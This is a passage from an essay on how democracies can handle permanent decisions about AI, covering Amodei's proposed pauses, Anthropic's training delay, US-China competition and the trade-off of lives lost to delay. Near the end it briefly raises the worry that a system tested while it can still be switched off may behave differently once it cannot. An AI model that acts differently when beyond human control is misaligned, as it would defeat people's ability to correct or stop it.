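China's refusal makes sense in Przeworski's terms. Amodei combined his proposal with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, to keep the democracies ahead. China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States and may expect to do better later, so agreeing would mean accepting second place just when it thought its chances were improving. Mikhailov expects a slowdown to bring regulation that would hurt makers of cheap open models, so they have a similar worry.

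Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators, and OpenAI has agreed to some form of the arrangement. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not provided all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles. One would make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, although smaller-scale research continues. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg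 Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence.

None of this has stopped new releases. By December 4, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was available, according to thezvi, in *AI #197*.

### Another chance, or the same defeat later?

Suppose 45 percent of voters oppose a permanent decision and their share grows by two points a year. They lose 49 to 51 if the vote is held after two years, but win 51 to 49 if it is held after three. If their share is not growing, no delay will change the result, though it may give them a few more years of the life they wanted to keep.

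Delay therefore helps losers most when it ends in a vote and new evidence could change people's minds. A six-week postponement gives engineers time to improve security but is too short for anyone to organise a national campaign. A two-year delay from late 2026 would reach the federal elections of November 2028.

Faster AI progress makes delay less useful for persuasion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a year of public debate has to address what would once have been two years of change. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

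If the polls are right, most Americans already want slower AI and need representatives who will act on that view. The new Congress meets in January, when Anthropic plans to start training its model. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if safety work falls short, but without a law, his company can also end it whenever it is satisfied.

### Victims, rivals and choices that cannot be staged

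Delay can lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Someone who dies while waiting for a treatment cannot benefit from a later vote, so premise 3 fails for that person too.

A decision to slow the development of new models could be more acceptable to those who lose because the existing models would stay in use. Rodriguez thinks that today's models alone could transform medicine. But some patients may need discoveries that require better models. Suppose a year's delay leads to 10,000 deaths but lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people. On average, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers that chance by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so people who care equally about saving lives can disagree about whether to wait.

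Another objection is that a rival country may act first. People at home would then live with a permanent decision made by foreigners they can't vote against. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American work. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese competitors would also wait longer to copy it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on the computing power American companies may use would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

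These estimates are uncertain, and Chinese companies might steal models before release or find better methods themselves. But the estimates weaken the claim that any American delay would give China a decisive lead. A short trial in a benefits office hardly affects that contest.

The hardest objection is that some choices cannot be made in stages. A company can give a few users access to a model first, but publishing the weights is a single step. A government can test an AI system while people can still switch it off, but the test may not show how the system would behave if they no longer could. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July letter wrote that developers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. A trial can provide some evidence before such a choice, but it cannot guarantee that the losers will be able to reverse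 the decision later.

A majority that makes a permanent AI decision has to offer the losers something other than the hope of winning later. Compensation gives them money or other benefits in return for what they cannot win back. Courts can protect some of their interests no matter who holds the majority. A minority veto lets them block the decision themselves.
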